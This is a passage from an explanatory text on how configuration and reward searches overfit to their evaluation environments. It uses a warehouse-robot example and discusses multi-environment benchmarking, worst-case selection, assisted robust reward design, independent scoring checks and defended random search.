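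60 + 4.74c_k > 70 + 0.95c_k,

which means that c_k must exceed about 2.64. This takes about 145 configurations of each kind, compared with three when there is only one building.

| Configurations of each kind | Chance that the winner is specialised, one building | Chance that the winner is specialised, ten buildings | Winner's average in a new building, after tuning in one | Winner's average in a new building, after tuning in ten |
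|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 2% | 67.4 | 69.8 |
| 3 | 49% | 4% | 65.1 | 69.6 |
| 10 | 83% | 8% | 61.7 | 69.2 |
| 50 | over 99% | 24% | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 94% | 60.0 | 60.6 |

The ten buildings protect a moderate-sized search from overfitting, but a large enough search overfits to them too. With n buildings, the best robust configuration stays ahead on average if n exceeds about 1.44 × c_k². A search over 1,000 configurations of each kind therefore needs about 16 buildings. The required number grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of configurations, so a few more buildings can be enough for a much larger search.

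Designers who already repeat their tests can get a much better estimate from the same number of runs by spreading them across several buildings, although someone has to build the extra simulations. In the earlier example, ten runs in one building left a typical error of 8.9 parcels, whereas one run in each of ten buildings would leave an error of 4.6.

The buildings also have to differ in ways that affect a configuration's gains. Suppose the designers copy all their floor plans from one architect, so that a configuration's gains in any two of the buildings have a correlation of 0.3. The specialised configurations' spread then never falls below about 8 parcels, however many of this architect's buildings the designers add.

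### One configuration for many tasks

Patterson and colleagues turned this kind of averaging into a benchmark procedure for reinforcement learning:

1. Run every configuration a few times in every environment.
2. Convert the scores to a common scale, so that no environment dominates the average.
3. Choose the single configuration with the best average across all environments.
4. Run that configuration many more times in each environment, and report these new results.

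One simulation covered 10,000 studies that each tuned a single configuration per algorithm across six environments, with only three runs per configuration in each environment. Every study ranked the four algorithms correctly overall, whereas three runs often gave a wrong ranking when studies tuned separately for each environment. Shared tuning does better partly because each configuration's average rests on 18 runs instead of three, and partly because ranking algorithms overall is easier than ranking them in each environment. The rankings within single environments remained unreliable.

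The procedure also reduces the loss from choosing the wrong configuration. For DQN with ten or fewer runs, tuning the settings separately for each environment produced a loss several times larger. The whole procedure used about 1,760 hours of processor time, compared with about 2,210 for separate tuning with ten runs per configuration.

The main drawback of a shared configuration is weaker performance in individual environments. None of the five algorithms that Patterson and colleagues tested performed well in every environment with a single configuration. A company that installs robots in forty known buildings might get better results by tuning each robot on site, if it can test safely there. A shared configuration is more useful when the next building isn't known in advance.

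### Randomised, worst-case and deliberately hard environments

A randomised simulator generates a new building for each run, within ranges that the designers set for aisle width, floor friction, traffic and so on. A gain that depends on one floor plan then varies between runs like noise, and averaging removes it. But the ranges stay fixed. If the simulator never generates a route longer than 40 seconds, the 45-second limit can still score best, however many buildings it generates. The ranges can also be too wide. If some simulated floors are as slippery as ice, the search may favour a robot that drives slowly everywhere, even though no customer has such a floor.

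Designers can also judge each configuration by its worst result rather than its average. In the example with ten buildings and 1,000 configurations of each kind, choosing by the average picks a specialised configuration 94% of the time. Choosing by the worst result picks one about 0.1% of the time, because a specialised configuration would need to be lucky in all ten buildings.

Choosing the configuration that does best in its worst environment can be far too cautious. A configuration that delivers 80 parcels in nine buildings and 50 in the tenth would lose to one that delivers 55 everywhere. The choice also depends heavily on a single building, which may be unusual or contain a bug. In Patterson and colleagues' experiments, choosing by the worst environment gave much the same results as choosing by the average, with slightly less variation between studies.

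The same choice arises within one environment. For DQN on Cartpole, a learning rate of 2⁻¹⁰ gave the best single runs, 2⁻⁹ gave the best average, and 2⁻⁷ was the safest against very bad runs.

Designers can search for hard environments instead of waiting for them to turn up. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, built a system that does this for reward designers. Like inverse reward design, it treats the designer's reward weights as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that the weights produce good behaviour in the environments the designer has seen, and keeps a range of possible true rewards consistent with that assumption. It then searches for the environment that would best narrow the range. The designer revises the weights to work there, and the cycle repeats.

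He and Dragan tested the system on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the system led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In one, the road was almost empty, but the car crashed into one of only two other vehicles.

Fourteen robotics experts then used the system to write rewards. Their rewards led to fewer violations of seven rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, than rewards written using the other two ways of choosing environments. All the experts came from the researchers' own institution, and the driving task was simple, so this is limited evidence about real cars.

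The system can only propose environments from a set its designers supply. He and Dragan acknowledge that failures will still come as a surprise if the real world differs greatly from that set. The search also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to plan a drive for every plausible reward in every candidate environment.

All of these methods eventually produce another fixed set of environments, because every building that influences the choice becomes part of the evaluation environment, including the hard ones that designers add after a failure. An unbiased check needs buildings that weren't used in the search, and preferably more than a few. A specialised configuration with a true average of 60 would average 70 or more in five unseen buildings about 7% of the time. If the designers resume the search every time this check fails, they gradually tune to those five buildings as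 well. Limiting how much designers learn from each check, as the Ladder does for leaderboards, slows this down but doesn't prevent it.

### When the score itself is wrong

Adding environments does not fix a bug in the scoring code, so the final check needs a measure that doesn't share the score's faults. For the warehouse, the designers could compare the simulator's count with the number of parcels that arrive at the loading dock.

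In He and Dragan's study, the drives that the experts rated as the clearest failures broke none of the seven rules, and in several of them the car only narrowly avoided a collision. A search that used rule violations as its score would not have penalized these drives. Human ratings are slow to collect, and people can overlook faults too.

A second measure stays independent only while it doesn't influence the search. If designers revise the configuration until it passes the second measure, they are tuning to that measure too. This is also why some alignment tests are held back.

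Designers can also find out how the winner gets its score by breaking the score down by hour, route or type of order and comparing it with the runner-up's. If the winner's whole lead comes from abandoned deliveries, they know to test it where routes are longer. Watching single runs can reveal patterns that are lost in an average, such as DQN's split between very good and very bad runs on Cartpole. Inspection works less well when the exploit looks like sensible behaviour, and it takes time, so designers can usually do it only for a few finalists.

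### Reporting the search

To correct a winning score for luck, for instance with the deflated Sharpe ratio, readers need to know how many configurations the designers tried. That number is easy to understate. *GeNeX* points out that checking the validation score repeatedly during training adds to the overfitting. A team that trains 30 configurations and keeps the best of 20 saved versions of each has compared 600 scores. Versions from the same training run resemble each other, so the 600 scores provide fewer than 600 independent chances to be lucky, but probably more than 30.

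Eimer and colleagues recommend reporting the tuning seeds, the test seeds, the range of settings searched, the tuning budget and how the final configuration was chosen. They also recommend giving every method in a comparison the same tuning budget, because a carefully tuned new method can easily beat an old one that was barely tuned. Fregonara and colleagues found that methods tuned on test data have an unfair advantage over those tuned on validation data, so researchers should also say which data they used for tuning.

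Even a complete report of one search can mislead, because the result may depend on which settings were searched. In one comparison of the Nesterov and Heavy Ball methods for training a language model, Nesterov did better when the grid had nine learning rates from 1 to 40, but Heavy Ball did better when it had only 10, 20, 30 and 40. Two researchers could each choose one of these grids in good faith and publish opposite conclusions.

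*Defended random search* protects against this by requiring several searches to agree. Researchers run K × R random trials, divide them into R groups of K, and draw a conclusion from each group separately. They accept the conclusion only if all R groups support it. To guarantee protection, they also have to limit how much the permitted search ranges can differ. Suppose that switching from one permitted range to another changes the probability of any set of configurations by at most a factor of e^γ. Then nobody with a budget of t trials can reliably produce both a conclusion and its opposite, provided that

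R ≥ √(t × e^(γK) / K).

With γ = 0.1, groups of 10 trials and a budget of 10,000 trials, 53 groups are enough, so an honest researcher needs 530 trials to guard against someone who can run 10,000. The number of trials needed rises quickly with group size. With groups of 50, the same protection takes 173 groups, or 8,650 trials.

A looser version draws many random samples of the trials and accepts a conclusion if enough of the samples support it. When researchers applied this to an image classifier, about 79% of the samples contradicted the claim that a simple training method called SGD beats the more elaborate Adam. They could reject the claim if they required 75% of the samples to agree, but at 80% they could draw no conclusion.

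Defended random search makes a conclusion less dependent on how researchers set up the search, but all the trials still run in the same evaluation environment. In the warehouse, a 45-second limit could beat a 90-second one in all 53 groups, and that result would be correct for that building but may not hold in another.
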